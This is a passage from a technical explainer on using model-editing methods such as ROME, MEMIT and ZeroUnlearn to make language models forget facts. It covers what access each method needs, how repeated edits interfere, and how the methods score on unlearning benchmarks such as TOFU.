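The empty response keeps the same loss but replaces "Paris" with a string that carries no information. This string can be "dummy", which is nonsense but which users are unlikely to mistake for a fact, or "I don't know", which is easier to understand. Patil and colleagues deleted CounterFact facts from GPT-J with each string and gave an attacker 20 guesses at each old answer. An attacker who read the model's hidden states found the answer for 36.8% of facts after the "dummy" edits and 54.9% after the "I don't know" edits. An attacker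 who only reworded the prompt succeeded for 29.0% and 32.8%, respectively. Patil and colleagues therefore used "dummy" in their main experiments. The difference may be because CounterFact's prompts are unfinished sentences, and "I don't know" is an odd way to continue "the city of".

Fact erasure instead uses gradient descent to lower the probability of "Seattle" directly, without specifying a replacement. Suppose the model originally gave "Seattle" 80%, "Portland" 8% and all other tokens a combined 12%. If "Seattle" fell to zero and the other tokens kept their relative proportions, "Portland" would rise to 40%, and the user would probably get a false answer that nobody chose. A real edit need not keep those proportions, so the editor can't predict which false answer the user will get.

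Fact erasure also requires the editor to know the secret, whereas an editor who writes "dummy" over a home address needs the person's name and a suitable prompt, but not the address.

The avoidant answer is meant to give the model some context about what to forget. Hossain and Kagal used TOFU, a benchmark of questions about fictitious authors, and had GPT-4 write these target answers. They instructed it to act as if it knew nothing about the author, to offer something relevant that it did know, and to be as brief as possible. When the question was about Hsiao Yun-Hwa's popular books, GPT-4 disclaimed any information about them and then mentioned *Pride and Prejudice*.

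Such long targets are hard for ROME. The probability of a sentence is the product of the probabilities of its $T$ tokens, so the loss becomes a sum:

$$-\log P_z[a \mid p] = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log P_z[a_t \mid p, a_1, \dots, a_{t-1}]$$

A single vector $z$, placed at the subject's last token, has to make every token in the target sentence likely. Hossain and Kagal used ROME to edit Llama-2-7B for every question in their forget set, which was a tenth of the benchmark. The edited model's accuracy in giving the new target was 98.5% for "dummy", 4.6% for false answers and 9.0% for avoidant ones. When the target was "dummy", the model answered a question about a novelist's genre by repeating that word over and over. With the longer targets, it produced gibberish.

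Hossain and Kagal blame the complexity of these targets and the number of edits. ROME's key may have made the problem worse, because it depends on the subject, not the question. If the subject of each edit was the author's name, all the edits about one author wrote to nearly the same key. The "dummy" edits wrote the same thing there each time, while each of the others replaced the previous sentence with a different one.

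### Is forgetting the same as editing to an empty answer?

The case for treating such edits as unlearning comes from Li and colleagues, who compare what each requires of a model. Let $f_0$ be the original model, $X$ the set of prompts that ask for the fact, $y$ the old answer, and $\varnothing$ a refusal such as "I don't know". Their two conditions are:

$$\underbrace{f_{\text{edit}}(x) \begin{cases} = \varnothing & \text{if } x \in X \\ = f_0(x) & \text{if } x \notin X \end{cases}}_{\text{editing to a refusal}} \qquad \underbrace{f_{\text{unlearn}}(x) \begin{cases} \neq y & \text{if } x \in X \\ = f_0(x) & \text{if } x \notin X \end{cases}}_{\text{unlearning}}$$

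An edited model must output the refusal, while an unlearned model only has to avoid outputting "Seattle", so any model that meets the first condition also meets the second. But a model that answers "Paris" or "dummy" meets the second condition too, so choosing the refusal as the target requires a further premise. Li and colleagues argue that a successfully unlearned model should behave as the base model does with data it has never seen. They add that models tuned to follow instructions typically respond to questions about such data by expressing ignorance.

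This premise is doubtful. GPT-2 XL and GPT-J only continue text, and they would probably complete "the city of" with some city even if their training data had never mentioned the Space Needle. Models tuned to answer questions can also invent answers.

Some evidence comes from Hossain and Kagal's comparison, which includes a Llama-2-7B model trained on TOFU without the forget set. On a scale from 0 to 1, its answers to the forget-set questions had a word overlap of 0.408 with the true answers, while a model trained to give non-answers such as "I don't know" scored 0.053. The retrained model evidently did not usually refuse. It seems to have answered in the style of its other TOFU answers, presumably with invented details. If the goal is to match retraining, a refusal would therefore be the wrong output here, though users may well prefer it to an invented answer.

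The conditions also depend on what $X$ contains. If it contains only the prompt used for the edit, both conditions require the model to answer "Seattle", as before, when asked "Which city is home to the Space Needle?" Li and colleagues clearly don't intend this, since they also test reworded questions. $X$ must therefore include every prompt that asks for the fact, and nobody can list them all.

Another gap between these conditions and a real model is that $f(x)$ is a single output, while a language model produces probabilities. If the refusal had a probability of 95%, about where ROME's search can stop, and "Seattle" had the remaining 5%, the model's most likely output would satisfy both conditions, but a user who sampled 20 answers would still have a 64% chance of seeing "Seattle" at least once.

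Editing the model to refuse therefore literally meets the unlearning condition on the prompts where the edit works, but neither condition refers to the weights.

### Refusals fitted to each question

A stock refusal has drawbacks even as a way of changing outputs. Li and colleagues found that when they drew the targets at random from a set of "I don't know" sentences, the edited models' answers could be misleading or fail to mention the person or thing in the question. The edits also carried over less well to reworded questions.

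Their remedy, called self-improvement, adds a step before the edit. Given instructions and a few examples, the original model drafts a refusal to each question in the forget set. The refusal mentions the subject of the question without giving any information about it. For a question about the US president, it might be "Sorry, I can't provide the knowledge of USA's president." The draft then becomes the edit target. Drafting the refusals changes no weights and doesn't need a second model such as GPT-4.

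Li and colleagues tested self-improvement on Llama-2-7B with two newer editing methods, but not with ROME. WISE stores its edits in a separate side memory, and AlphaEdit is a version of MEMIT that restricts the weight change to directions that should leave other knowledge alone. Twenty people rated the answers from 1 to 5 for trustworthiness and for how well they fitted the question's content. The fit improved notably for both methods, as did forgetting on questions that GPT-4 had reworded. Trustworthiness rose for AlphaEdit but fell slightly for WISE, which still had the highest rating.

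It is unclear whether ROME would benefit from fitted refusals, which are long targets that differ from question to question. ROME failed with targets like that in Hossain and Kagal's experiment. An advantage of a stock refusal is that many questions can share it, and Li and colleagues use this to merge several questions into one edit.

### A weight change designed for removal

The methods so far change what an edit writes. Lin, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ZeroUnlearn*, changed the weight update itself, so that it also removes what the layer used to return. Take a single fact with key $k_f$ and old output $m_f = Wk_f$. Let $m_n$ be a neutral output, by default the one for the token that marks the end of a text, and let the columns of $K_0$ be ordinary keys from 100,000 Wikipedia entries. The new matrix should minimise

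$$(m_f^T\hat{W}k_f)^2 + \|\hat{W}k_f - m_n\|^2 + \|\hat{W}K_0 - WK_0\|_F^2$$

The last two terms resemble MEMIT's compromise between new and old pairs. The first term is the squared inner product of the old and new outputs, which is zero when they are orthogonal. ROME has no such term. In the 2×2 example, ROME changed the output for $k_*$ from $(1,1)$ to $(1,3)$. The inner product with the old output rose from 2 to 4, so the new output had a larger component along the old direction.

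Lin and colleagues don't trade this term off against the others but make it exactly zero. They multiply the old matrix from the left by a matrix $D$, so that $\hat{W} = DW$, and build into $D$ a projection that strips out the direction of $m_f$:

$$P = I - \frac{m_f m_f^T}{\|m_f\|^2}$$

For several facts, $P$ strips out all the directions that their old outputs span. With an added penalty $\|DW - W\|_F^2$, which keeps the change small, the best $D$ has a closed form:

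$$D = P(A + W)W^T\left[W(B + I)W^T\right]^{-1}$$

$$A = m_nk_f^T + WK_0K_0^T, \qquad B = k_fk_f^T + K_0K_0^T$$

In the 2×2 example, where $K_0K_0^T$ is $C$, taking $(1,3)$ as the neutral output gives

$$\hat{W} \approx \begin{pmatrix}0.38 & -0.79\\ -0.38 & 0.79\end{pmatrix}$$

This matrix maps $k_*$ to about $(-0.41, 0.41)$, which is orthogonal to $(1,1)$. It can't output $(1,3)$, because all its outputs now lie on the line through the origin and $(1,-1)$. The damage looks worse in two dimensions than it would in a language model, whose layers typically have more than a thousand. Deleting 50 facts removes at most 50 of those dimensions.

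However, the projection applies to the layer's output for every key, so the layer can no longer produce anything in the direction of $m_f$, whatever the subject. $m_f$ is also not specific to Seattle. As in ROME, the key does not depend on the relation, so $m_f$ is whatever the layer contributes about the Space Needle, perhaps including its height and architect. Lin and colleagues edit only three layers, so attention or the other MLP layers may still supply "Seattle".

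Lin and colleagues tested the method by deleting 50 facts at a time, using ten random selections. The table gives their results for Qwen-3-4B as percentages. The "old answer" columns show the old answer's average probability after the edits (lower is better), and the "neighbours" column shows accuracy on related facts that the model should keep.

| Method | CounterFact: old answer | CounterFact: old answer, reworded prompt | CounterFact: neighbours | zsRE: old answer |
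|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 14.4 | 14.1 | 12.8 | 30.6 |
| ROME | 14.2 | 13.9 | 13.1 | 30.7 |
| MEMIT | 0.8 | 3.8 | 12.8 | 29.0 |
| AlphaEdit | 0.6 | 2.6 | 12.5 | 28.5 |
| ZeroUnlearn | 0.0 | 2.2 | 9.4 | 25.4 |

ROME's scores are almost identical to the unedited model's, both here and in most of the other tests. A successful edit towards the end-of-text token would have made the old answer less likely. ROME normally makes such edits successfully, and 96% of them succeeded in Hossain and Kagal's check on zsRE with Llama-2-7B. The ROME edits in this comparison probably did not take effect, so we can learn little about ROME from it.

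The comparison with MEMIT is more informative, and it favours ZeroUnlearn less clearly than Lin and colleagues suggest. On CounterFact, MEMIT nearly eliminated the old answer without measurably reducing accuracy on neighbouring facts. ZeroUnlearn removed the last 0.8 points, but the model lost more than a quarter of its accuracy on neighbouring facts. On zsRE, ZeroUnlearn lowered the old answer's probability further than MEMIT did, but about five-sixths of that probability remained.

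For larger deletions, Lin and colleagues use a variant that adds a matrix to $W$ instead of multiplying $W by one. Solving for it exactly would require inverting a matrix with at least a million rows, so they use gradient descent. When they deleted 1,000 CounterFact facts from Llama-3.2-3B, the old answer's probability fell from 22.1% to 0.0%, compared with 13.8% for MEMIT. On reworded prompts, it was 5.1% with the variant and 14.5% with MEMIT. Accuracy on neighbours again fell further than with MEMIT, from 20.6% to 12.4% rather than 17.8%.

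Lin and colleagues describe a score of 0% on CounterFact as complete removal of the information. Their results on RWKU, a benchmark for unlearning real-world knowledge, are much weaker. At RWKU's first difficulty level, ZeroUnlearn lowered the score for the old answers from 39.7% to 35.7%, and MEMIT lowered it to 38.0%.

ZeroUnlearn depends less on its target than ROME does. On CounterFact, Llama-3.2-3B gave the old answer a probability of 1% or less whether the neutral target was an end-of-text marker, "I don't know." or "Hello." Lin and colleagues also tried removing the target and using only the projection. For Qwen-3-4B on zsRE, this made almost no difference to the old answer's probability, which was 25.6% without a target and 25.4% with one. For Llama-3.1-8B, the difference was larger, with 36.0% without a target and 32.7% with one.

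Lin and colleagues also plotted an edited layer's outputs before and after the deletion. The outputs after ZeroUnlearn formed a separate cluster, while those after MEMIT and AlphaEdit largely overlapped with the originals. They take this as confirmation that the sensitive information was removed from the model's internal representations. But ZeroUnlearn's projection is designed to push that layer's outputs away from the originals, so the plot can't show whether the rest of the model still contains the answer.

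## Why does ROME need full access to the weights?

A ROME edit overwrites a weight matrix in the model, whether the edit target is "Paris", "dummy" or an end-of-text token. Before that, the editor has to read vectors from inside the model, insert trial vectors and compute gradients. Shankar and colleagues list ROME, MEMIT and MEND as requiring full weight access, and several unlearning methods as requiring little or none.

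### What each step reads and writes

The table lists the operations in a ROME edit of GPT-2 XL and compares them with what three more limited kinds of access allow. A text-only interface returns only the model's answers. Some interfaces also return next-token probabilities. With a hosted fine-tuning service, a customer uploads example texts and the company trains a copy of its model on them. The customer can query the trained copy but never receives its weights.

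| Step | What the editor reads or writes | Text-only interface | Interface with probabilities | Hosted fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the layer (once per model) | Reads hidden states and overwrites them during a run | No | No | No |
| Find the key $k_*$ | Reads the vector that enters $W$ at the subject's last token, in 20 short texts | No | No | No |
| Estimate $C$ (once per layer) | Reads the vector that enters $W$ at 100,000 Wikipedia tokens | No | No | No |
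| Try out a value $z$ | Replaces the layer's output at the subject's last token during a run | No | No | No |
| Measure the loss | Reads the output probabilities with $z$ in place | No | Only without $z$ | Only without $z$, if the service returns probabilities |
| Improve $z$ | Reads the gradient of the loss with respect to $z$ | No | No | No (the company computes gradients for its own training but keeps them) |
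| Write the pair | Adds a matrix to $W$ | No | No | No (the weights change, but the company's training procedure determines how) |

An interface that returns probabilities comes closest to being useful in the search for the value, because ROME's loss consists entirely of output probabilities. But the search requires the probabilities the model gives when $z$ replaces the layer's real output, and a customer can't make that replacement. If the company allowed it, the customer could estimate the gradient by slightly changing each of the 1,600 entries of $z$ in turn and measuring how the loss changes. This would take about 32,000 evaluations of the loss over 20 steps, while someone who can differentiate the model gets the whole gradient from one backward pass per step.

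The matrix $C$ is the largest object in the calculation, with 6,400 rows and 6,400 columns. It has about 41 million entries, four times as many as the matrix that ROME edits. It can't have an inverse unless the sample contains at least 6,400 keys, and Meng and colleagues collect far more than that. Since $C$ doesn't depend on the fact, one person with the weights can compute it and share it with others who have the same model, but it would be of no use to a customer without the weights.

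A fine-tuning service lets customers influence how the weights change by choosing the training examples. In *LUNE*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained models with about 7 billion parameters to forget facts by using deliberate contradictions, such as answering a question about the capital of France with "The capital of France is not Paris." A customer could upload pairs like these, but the result would be ordinary fine-tuning, and the customer couldn't pick the key or use $C$ to limit the change for other subjects. In the CounterFact tests, plain fine-tuning spoiled many answers about neighbouring subjects, even though it changed only one matrix in one layer.

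### A small change that depends on the whole model

In GPT-2 XL, $W$ is 1,600 by 6,400, which is consistent with the model's total size. Hidden states have 1,600 entries, so each layer has $4 \times 1{,}600^2$ weights in its attention matrices and $8 \times 1{,}600^2$ in its two MLP matrices. That is 30.7 million weights per layer and 1.47 billion across all 48 layers. Most of the model's remaining weights are in the vocabulary vectors. $W$ has 10.24 million weights, about 0.7% of the model's total.

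The edit is made up of the column $\Lambda$ and the row $(C^{-1}k_*)^T$, which together have 8,000 entries, about one for every 190,000 weights in the model. At four bytes each, the entries take up 32 kilobytes. The key doesn't depend on the relation, so the row is the same for every edit about the Space Needle, apart from differences caused by the random prefixes, and only the 1,600 numbers in the column change.

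Finding these numbers still requires the whole model. The key at layer 18 depends on everything the layers below compute from the words "Space Needle". The value has to produce "Paris" after passing through all the layers above, so the search for it must run those layers forwards and backpropagate through them. Another model with the same architecture but different weights would need different numbers.

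Liu and colleagues object that ROME and MEMIT require full model access and "large-scale weight modifications". ROME's modifications are large-scale only in the number of entries they change. Liu and colleagues' own method uses low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the trained weights and learns a matrix $AB^T$ to add to each chosen weight matrix. An adapter of rank $r$ for $W$ would have $r(1{,}600 + 6{,}400)$ learned numbers, so a rank-one adapter would be the same size as a ROME update.

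LoRA saves memory by training fewer parameters, but the trainer needs just as much access to the model. Liu and colleagues typically train 0.1% to 1% as many parameters as the model contains, and they point out that they still have to send gradients back through the frozen layers.

### Moving ROME to another architecture

Anyone editing a model with ROME also has to know how the model works internally. Meng and colleagues designed ROME for transformers, which have an obvious matrix to edit in their MLP layers. Mamba, a language model with a different architecture, has neither MLP layers nor attention. Sen Sharma, Atkinson and Bau therefore had to work out where to make the edit before they could apply ROME to it in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024).

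Mamba consists of a stack of identical blocks, and each block processes a token along two paths. One path brings in information from earlier tokens, much as attention does. The other is a gate that regulates how much of this information gets through. The block multiplies the two results entry by entry and applies an output matrix:

$$o = W_o\,(s \otimes g)$$

Here $s$ is the output of the path for earlier tokens, $g$ is the gate, and $o$ is what the block adds to the hidden state. Two more matrices, $W_a$ and $W_g$, feed the two paths. ROME's formula works for any matrix that turns keys into values, so $W_o$, $W_a$ and $W_g$ were all candidates. For $W_o$, the key would be $s \otimes g$, which is twice as long as the hidden state.

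Causal tracing did not settle the choice. Sen Sharma and colleagues traced 400 facts by swapping the subject for another, such as Michael Jordan for Pelé, instead of adding noise. As in transformers, hidden states at the subject's last token had strong effects in the early and middle layers. In a transformer, the MLP layers have strong effects there but not at the end of the prompt. No component of the traced model showed this pattern. The gate came closest, but its effects were weak.

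They therefore tried ROME on all three matrices at every layer, using 2,000 records from CounterFact. Edits to each matrix scored high at some early to middle layers. However, edits to $W_a$ in early layers generalized poorly to paraphrases, and edits to $W_g$ suddenly failed at some middle layers. Editing the output matrix $W_o$ worked best overall, although the tracing results and the analogy with transformers could have suggested $W_g$.

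The update formula transferred unchanged, which suggests that ROME can work on models other than the one it was built for. But choosing which matrix to edit took a detailed diagram of the architecture and thousands of trial edits. A company that keeps its weights private may well keep that diagram private too.

### Forgetting with less access

Several methods leave the weights alone and act on what goes into the model, what comes out of it or what happens in between.

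SERAC puts a filter in front of the model. *Memory-Based Model Editing at Scale* (2022) describes how to train its two parts, a scope classifier and a counterfactual model. The classifier predicts whether a stored edit applies to an incoming prompt. If it does, the counterfactual model answers in line with the edit, and otherwise the original model answers. Both parts learn from a collection of edits, each with prompts that it should and shouldn't affect. To make the system forget the Space Needle's location, the operator could store "Where is the Space Needle?" with "I don't know" as its answer.

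According to Shankar and colleagues, SERAC has two drawbacks. It removes nothing from the weights, and it has to store the forget data. Storage may be less of a problem than it sounds, because an entry that pairs a question with a refusal doesn't have to contain the secret answer. But the operator still has to keep a list of the people and topics the model should not discuss, and that list may itself be sensitive.

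Prompts can have a similar effect without extra models. A language model can pick up a task from a few examples placed before the user's question, which is called in-context learning. *In-Context Unlearning* (2023) uses this for forgetting. The prompt includes the training example that the model should forget, but with the wrong label. For instance, if the model was trained on a film review labeled negative, the prompt would label it positive. IKE (in-context knowledge editing) similarly changes facts by giving the model the new fact and demonstrations of how to use it.

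These methods only require sending text to the model, so they work on closed models. But *Machine Unlearning in Generative AI* (2024) cautions that they change the immediate output and leave the unwanted knowledge in the model's parameters. Anyone who can query the model without the prompt gets the old behaviour. Someone also has to keep the examples to be forgotten and send them with each query, which Shankar and colleagues note may defeat the privacy purpose.

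Shankar and colleagues also list soft prompts as requiring no weight access. A soft prompt is a sequence of learned vectors used in place of words. Learning them normally requires gradients through the model, and using them requires an interface that accepts vectors instead of text. "No weight access" can therefore only mean that the method doesn't change any weights.

Logit-difference methods correct the model's output. A logit is the score a model gives to a token before it converts the scores to probabilities. *Offset Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2024) introduced a method called δ-Unlearning, which uses two small models that start out identical. The operator trains one of them to forget and leaves the other as it is. *Reversing the Forget-Retain Objectives* (2024) gives a formula for the combination, which in slightly simplified notation is

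$$\log p_f(y \mid x) = \log p(y \mid x) + \alpha\left[\log p_a(y \mid x) - \log p_0(y \mid x)\right]$$

Here $p$ is the probability from the large model, $p_a$ is the probability from the small model trained to forget, $p_0$ is the probability from the untrained copy, and $\alpha$ sets the strength. The results then need rescaling to sum to one.

Suppose again that the large model gives "Seattle" 80%, "Portland" 8% and all other tokens 12%. Training lowers the small model's probability for "Seattle" from 50% to 1% and raises "Portland" from 20% to 40%, while the other tokens rise in proportion from 30% to 59%. With $\alpha = 1$, the method divides the large model's 80% by 50 and doubles its 8%. After rescaling, "Seattle" has about 4% and "Portland" 39%. The large model still computes 80% for "Seattle" every time, and the method corrects it afterwards.

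*Reversing the Forget-Retain Objectives* proposes an alternative called unlearning from logit difference (ULD). ULD trains an assistant model to remember the forget set and forget the retain set, then subtracts the assistant's logits from the large model's. According to *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025), ULD produces fewer nonsensical outputs and does less damage to other knowledge than δ-Unlearning. However, the operator has to keep a model trained specifically to retain the information that the large model should forget.

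*Offset Unlearning for Large Language Models* calls its target "black-box", while *SoK* (2025) calls it "graybox". Either way, the method needs the large model's logits, and the small models must split text into the same tokens as the large one. The method also slows every answer, though the relative delay shrinks as the large model grows. *Offset Unlearning for Large Language Models* acknowledges that providers of closed models had already begun to restrict access to full logits in 2024.

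A more recent method comes closer to ROME. Zhai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Nullify*, leave the weights frozen and change the hidden states while the model processes a prompt:

$$h_t \leftarrow h_t + \alpha\,M h_\star$$

$h_t$ is the hidden state at token $t$, $h_\star$ is the hidden state at the prompt's last token, and $\alpha$ is again a strength. Zhai and colleagues compute a separate matrix $M$ for each of ten layers in Llama-2-7B. One factor of $M$ is a projection that removes the main directions found in the hidden states of questions that the model should still answer, so these questions receive almost no correction. The other factor maps what remains of the forget questions onto a direction $r$:

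$$r = \mu_{\text{ans}} - \mu_{\text{idk}}$$

$\mu_{\text{ans}}$ is the average hidden state after forget questions followed by their true answers, and $\mu_{\text{idk}}$ is the average after the same questions followed by "I don't know". When $\alpha$ is negative, the correction pushes the hidden states away from the answer and towards the refusal.

Zhai and colleagues treat $M$ as a full square matrix, but it has rank one because all forget questions share the same $r$. Its correction always points along $r$, and only the size and sign depend on the prompt. ROME's update works the same way, with $\Lambda$ as the fixed direction. The main difference in access is that Nullify needs no gradients. It computes its operator with a least-squares formula and one forward pass per prompt, and preparing and evaluating the operator took 5.2 minutes on one graphics card.

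On TOFU, Nullify kept the model's overall score on other knowledge at 0.62. Zhai and colleagues also compared its answers to the forgotten questions with those of a retrained model. The differences were not statistically significant, with a p-value of 0.96 when they removed 5% of the data and 0.58 when they removed 10%.

Their leakage tests are less reassuring. On plain questions, the true answer still appeared in 25.3% of Nullify's outputs, compared with 97.5% for the original model and 8.5% for the retrained one. Across six types of extraction prompt, Nullify and the retrained model both leaked 9.5% on average, but they differed widely on individual types, with Nullify leaking more on four and less on the other two.

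Nullify also requires reading and altering hidden states for every prompt, which only the party running the model can do. Building the operator requires the questions to forget, their true answers and a set of questions the model should still answer. Zhai and colleagues acknowledge that the operator suppresses answers only while it is active, and they did not test it against people who can switch it off. A copy of the weights alone would not include the forgetting, whereas a copy of a matrix edited by ROME includes the edit.

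### Who can edit a closed model, and who can edit an open one

With a closed model, only the developer can make a ROME edit. A person whose address the model reveals can ask the developer to remove it but can't do so themselves. Shankar and colleagues recount that OpenAI introduced ways for users to request erasure after Italy's data protection authority suspended ChatGPT in 2023. Someone who makes such a request can't inspect what the company does in response, so if the model stops giving the address, they may be unable to tell whether the company edited the weights, added a filter like SERAC or put an instruction in a hidden prompt.

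*LLM Unlearning Should Be Form-Independent* (2025) tests the case where the developer has applied an unlearning method and an outsider can only ask questions in ordinary language. It reports that unlearning methods do not reliably provide security even against this weak adversary. A business that builds on a closed model can add its own prompt or filter, but anyone who queries the model outside that business's product still gets the original answers.

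Anyone who has downloaded an open model's weights and has suitable hardware can edit their own copy. Meng and colleagues warn that people could use direct editing to add misinformation or bias. The developer can publish an edited version but can't change the copies that people already have. In principle, it could also distribute the edit as the 32-kilobyte pair of vectors, for others to add to their own copies. But nobody would have to apply it, and anyone looking for the deleted address could keep using the old file. The published vectors might also reveal whose address it was, because the editor calculates the row from the key for that person's name.

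## How well does editing forget, and what else does it damage?

Anyone with a model's weights can make a ROME edit, but a useful deletion also has to leave the rest of the model working. In two 2025 studies, one by Hossain and Kagal and the other by Li and colleagues, ROME removed nearly all the chosen answers, but the models also lost most of their other answers.

### Forgetting twenty invented authors

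The TOFU benchmark has 20 questions on each of 200 fictitious authors. A model can know about these authors only from TOFU, so retraining one without some of them takes little compute. Hossain and Kagal edited a Llama-2-7B fine-tuned on all 200 authors and compared the edited models with a Llama-2-7B fine-tuned on only 180. They made one edit for each of the 400 questions about the other 20.

TOFU's forget test relies on a truth ratio, which compares the probabilities a model gives to correct and incorrect answers. On the forget set, a higher ratio means a weaker preference for the correct answer. The test computes this ratio for every forget question, once with the edited model and once with the retrained one, and measures the largest gap between the two distributions:

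$$D = \max_r \left| F_{\text{edited}}(r) - F_{\text{retrained}}(r) \right|$$

$F(r)$ is the share of questions with a truth ratio of at most $r$. The p-value is the probability of a gap at least this large if both sets of ratios came from the same distribution. A p-value above 0.05 counts as a pass.

TOFU calculates utility from three metrics: the word overlap between the model's answer and the true answer, the true answer's probability, and the truth ratio. It measures each on the remaining invented authors, real authors and world facts, which gives nine scores. Utility is their harmonic mean, so a few very low scores pull it down sharply.

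| Method | Target | Forget test (p) | Utility | Word overlap, remaining invented authors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained model | – | 1 | 0.614 | 0.976 |
| ROME | "dummy" | 0.121 | 0.153 | 0.089 |
| ROME | False answer | no score | no score | 0.090 |
| ROME | Avoidant answer | no score | no score | 0.030 |
| IKE | "dummy" | below 0.001 | 0.338 | 0.283 |
| IKE | False answer | 0.249 | 0.473 | 0.290 |
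| IKE | Avoidant answer | below 0.001 | 0.452 | 0.251 |
| Gradient ascent | – | below 0.001 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Gradient difference | – | below 0.001 | 0.589 | 0.466 |
| KL minimisation | – | below 0.001 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Preference optimisation | "I don't know" | below 0.001 | 0.538 | 0.773 |

The last four rows show ordinary unlearning methods that fine-tune the model. Gradient ascent makes the model less likely to give the answers in the forget set. Gradient difference and KL minimisation do the same but are designed to preserve its behaviour on the retain set. Preference optimisation trains it to give non-answers.

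ROME with the "dummy" target passed the forget test, which all four fine-tuning methods failed. But the edit badly damaged the model, especially on questions that resembled the forgotten ones. Its word overlap with the true answers was 0.089 for the other invented authors and 0.126 for real authors, compared with 0.976 and 0.923 for the retrained model. The gap was smaller on world facts, at 0.626 against 0.897. With the other two targets, ROME damaged the model so badly that it produced no output for many questions.

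ROME's model passed the test despite its damage because its truth ratios were similar to the retrained model's. On the forgotten questions, the average was 0.697 for ROME's model and 0.674 for the retrained one, so both showed about equally little preference between true and false answers. But ROME's model mostly repeated "dummy", and its answers overlapped with the true ones only a tenth as much as the retrained model's did. The test can't distinguish a model that has forgotten 20 authors from one that has forgotten nearly all of them if their truth ratios are similar. It does catch some badly damaged models. The one produced by gradient ascent failed because its average ratio, 0.845, was too high.

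A p-value above 0.05 is also weak evidence that two models are alike, because it only means the test found no clear difference. With 400 questions, a model can pass with a gap of almost 0.1. The smallest version of TOFU has only 40 forget questions, so the gap can be as large as 0.3. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports a pass on that version with p = 0.054, but the same method failed by a wide margin when it had to forget 200 questions.

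Like ROME, a fine-tuning method called negative preference optimisation can pass the forgetting test by damaging the model. Ju, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested it on Llama-3.1-8B in *Null-Space Constrained Low-Rank Adaptation for Response-Specified Large Language Model Unlearning*. It passed when forgetting 5% of TOFU (p = 0.088), but the model's utility fell from 0.626 to 0.096.

IKE, which puts its edits in the prompt, did better than ROME when the targets were false answers, but it failed with the other two targets. Hossain and Kagal took the false answers from the wrong answers that TOFU supplies. The truth ratio probably uses the same wrong answers, in which case IKE's prompt contained material from the test.

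WISE, an editing method with a separate memory, kept its utility score at about 0.61 with every target but failed the forget test each time. The software did not apply WISE's edits when the model generated text, so the answers came from the unedited model. This also inflated its utility score.

### Forgetting forty real facts

To test deleting knowledge from the original training, Li and colleagues took 40 facts from TOFU's collection of real-world facts and edited Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B to refuse to give them. They used the rest of the collection to check for damage. Their main score is the share of the true answer's words that appear in the model's output.

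They also used PISTOL, a synthetic benchmark of 400 questions about sales and employment contracts. Here they first fine-tuned the models until every answer was correct, then tried to remove 20 of the answers. Each table cell gives the score on the forget set (lower is better), then the score on the retain set (higher is better).

| Method | World facts, Llama-2 | World facts, Mistral | Contracts, Llama-2 | Contracts, Mistral |
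|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 0.01 / 0.04 | 0.00 / 0.00 | 0.00 / 0.00 | 0.04 / 0.02 |
| MEMIT | 0.02 / 0.01 | – | 0.00 / 0.00 | – |
| AlphaEdit | 0.08 / 0.69 | 0.26 / 0.66 | 0.05 / 0.25 | 0.05 / 0.12 |
| WISE | 0.28 / 0.76 | 0.05 / 0.13 | 0.68 / 0.94 | 0.05 / 0.36 |
| GRACE | 0.65 / 0.82 | 0.93 / 0.82 | 1.00 / 1.00 | 1.00 / 1.00 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.00 / 0.00 | 0.00 / 0.00 | 0.16 / 0.69 | 0.27 / 0.76 |
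| Gradient difference | 0.30 / 0.62 | 0.00 / 0.52 | 0.25 / 0.80 | 0.22 / 0.76 |
| Preference optimisation | 0.36 / 0.45 | 0.03 / 0.43 | 0.18 / 0.86 | 0.00 / 0.06 |

Before any deletion, Llama-2 scored 0.82 on the world facts and Mistral 0.86. ROME's near-perfect forgetting on Llama-2 doesn't count as successful unlearning, because the model also lost almost everything it should have kept. AlphaEdit removed most of the 40 answers while keeping most of the others. When GPT-4 reworded the questions, AlphaEdit's forget score (lower means more forgotten) rose only from 0.08 to 0.14, while WISE's rose from 0.28 to 0.46.

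Editing did worse on the contracts, where gradient difference kept at least three-quarters of the retained answers on both models and AlphaEdit kept a quarter or less. These results, and WISE's retain score of 0.13 for Mistral's world facts, don't fit Li and colleagues' claim that WISE and AlphaEdit "consistently perform well across all settings". Their narrower conclusion, that editing is a strong baseline for knowledge from the original training, has better support. The comparison even puts editing at a disadvantage, because gradient difference trains on the retain set and the editing methods do not.

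A low forget score does not indicate the quality of the new answer. One model edited with AlphaEdit answered "204 years ago" when asked who wrote *Pride and Prejudice*.

### Why repeated edits interfere

A single ROME edit does limited damage on the usual tests, so the collapse must come from making many edits to the same matrix. After $n$ edits, with keys $k_1, \dots, k_n$, the matrix is

$$W_n = W + \sum_{i=1}^{n} \Lambda_i\,(C^{-1}k_i)^T$$

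and its output for any key $k$ has moved by

$$W_nk - Wk = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \Lambda_i\,(k_i^T C^{-1} k)$$

Every edited key that overlaps with $k$ contributes to this shift, even if $k$ itself belongs to an earlier edit. ROME guarantees the new value for an edited key only at the moment it makes the edit. Later edits can change that value and do nothing to protect it, because $C$ comes from a fixed sample of Wikipedia text and is not updated to account for earlier edits.

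The earlier 2×2 example shows how this happens. The edit made the key $(1,1)$ return $(1,3)$, but as a side effect it changed the output for $(0,1)$ from $(0,1)$ to $(0,2.6)$. Suppose we now use a second ROME edit to repair the damage:

$$\begin{pmatrix}1 & 0\\ 0.4 & 2.6\end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix}0\\ -1.6\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}0 & 1\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}1 & 0\\ 0.4 & 1\end{pmatrix}$$

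The key $(0,1)$ returns $(0,1)$ again, but $(1,1)$ now returns $(1,1.4)$. The repair has undone most of the first edit.

The shifts may be especially likely to add up in forgetting, because if every edit has the same target, such as "dummy", the vectors $\Lambda_i$ probably point in similar directions. A retained subject whose key resembles many of the edited keys would then receive many small shifts towards "dummy". This would explain why 400 edits about invented authors did more damage to other authors than to world facts.

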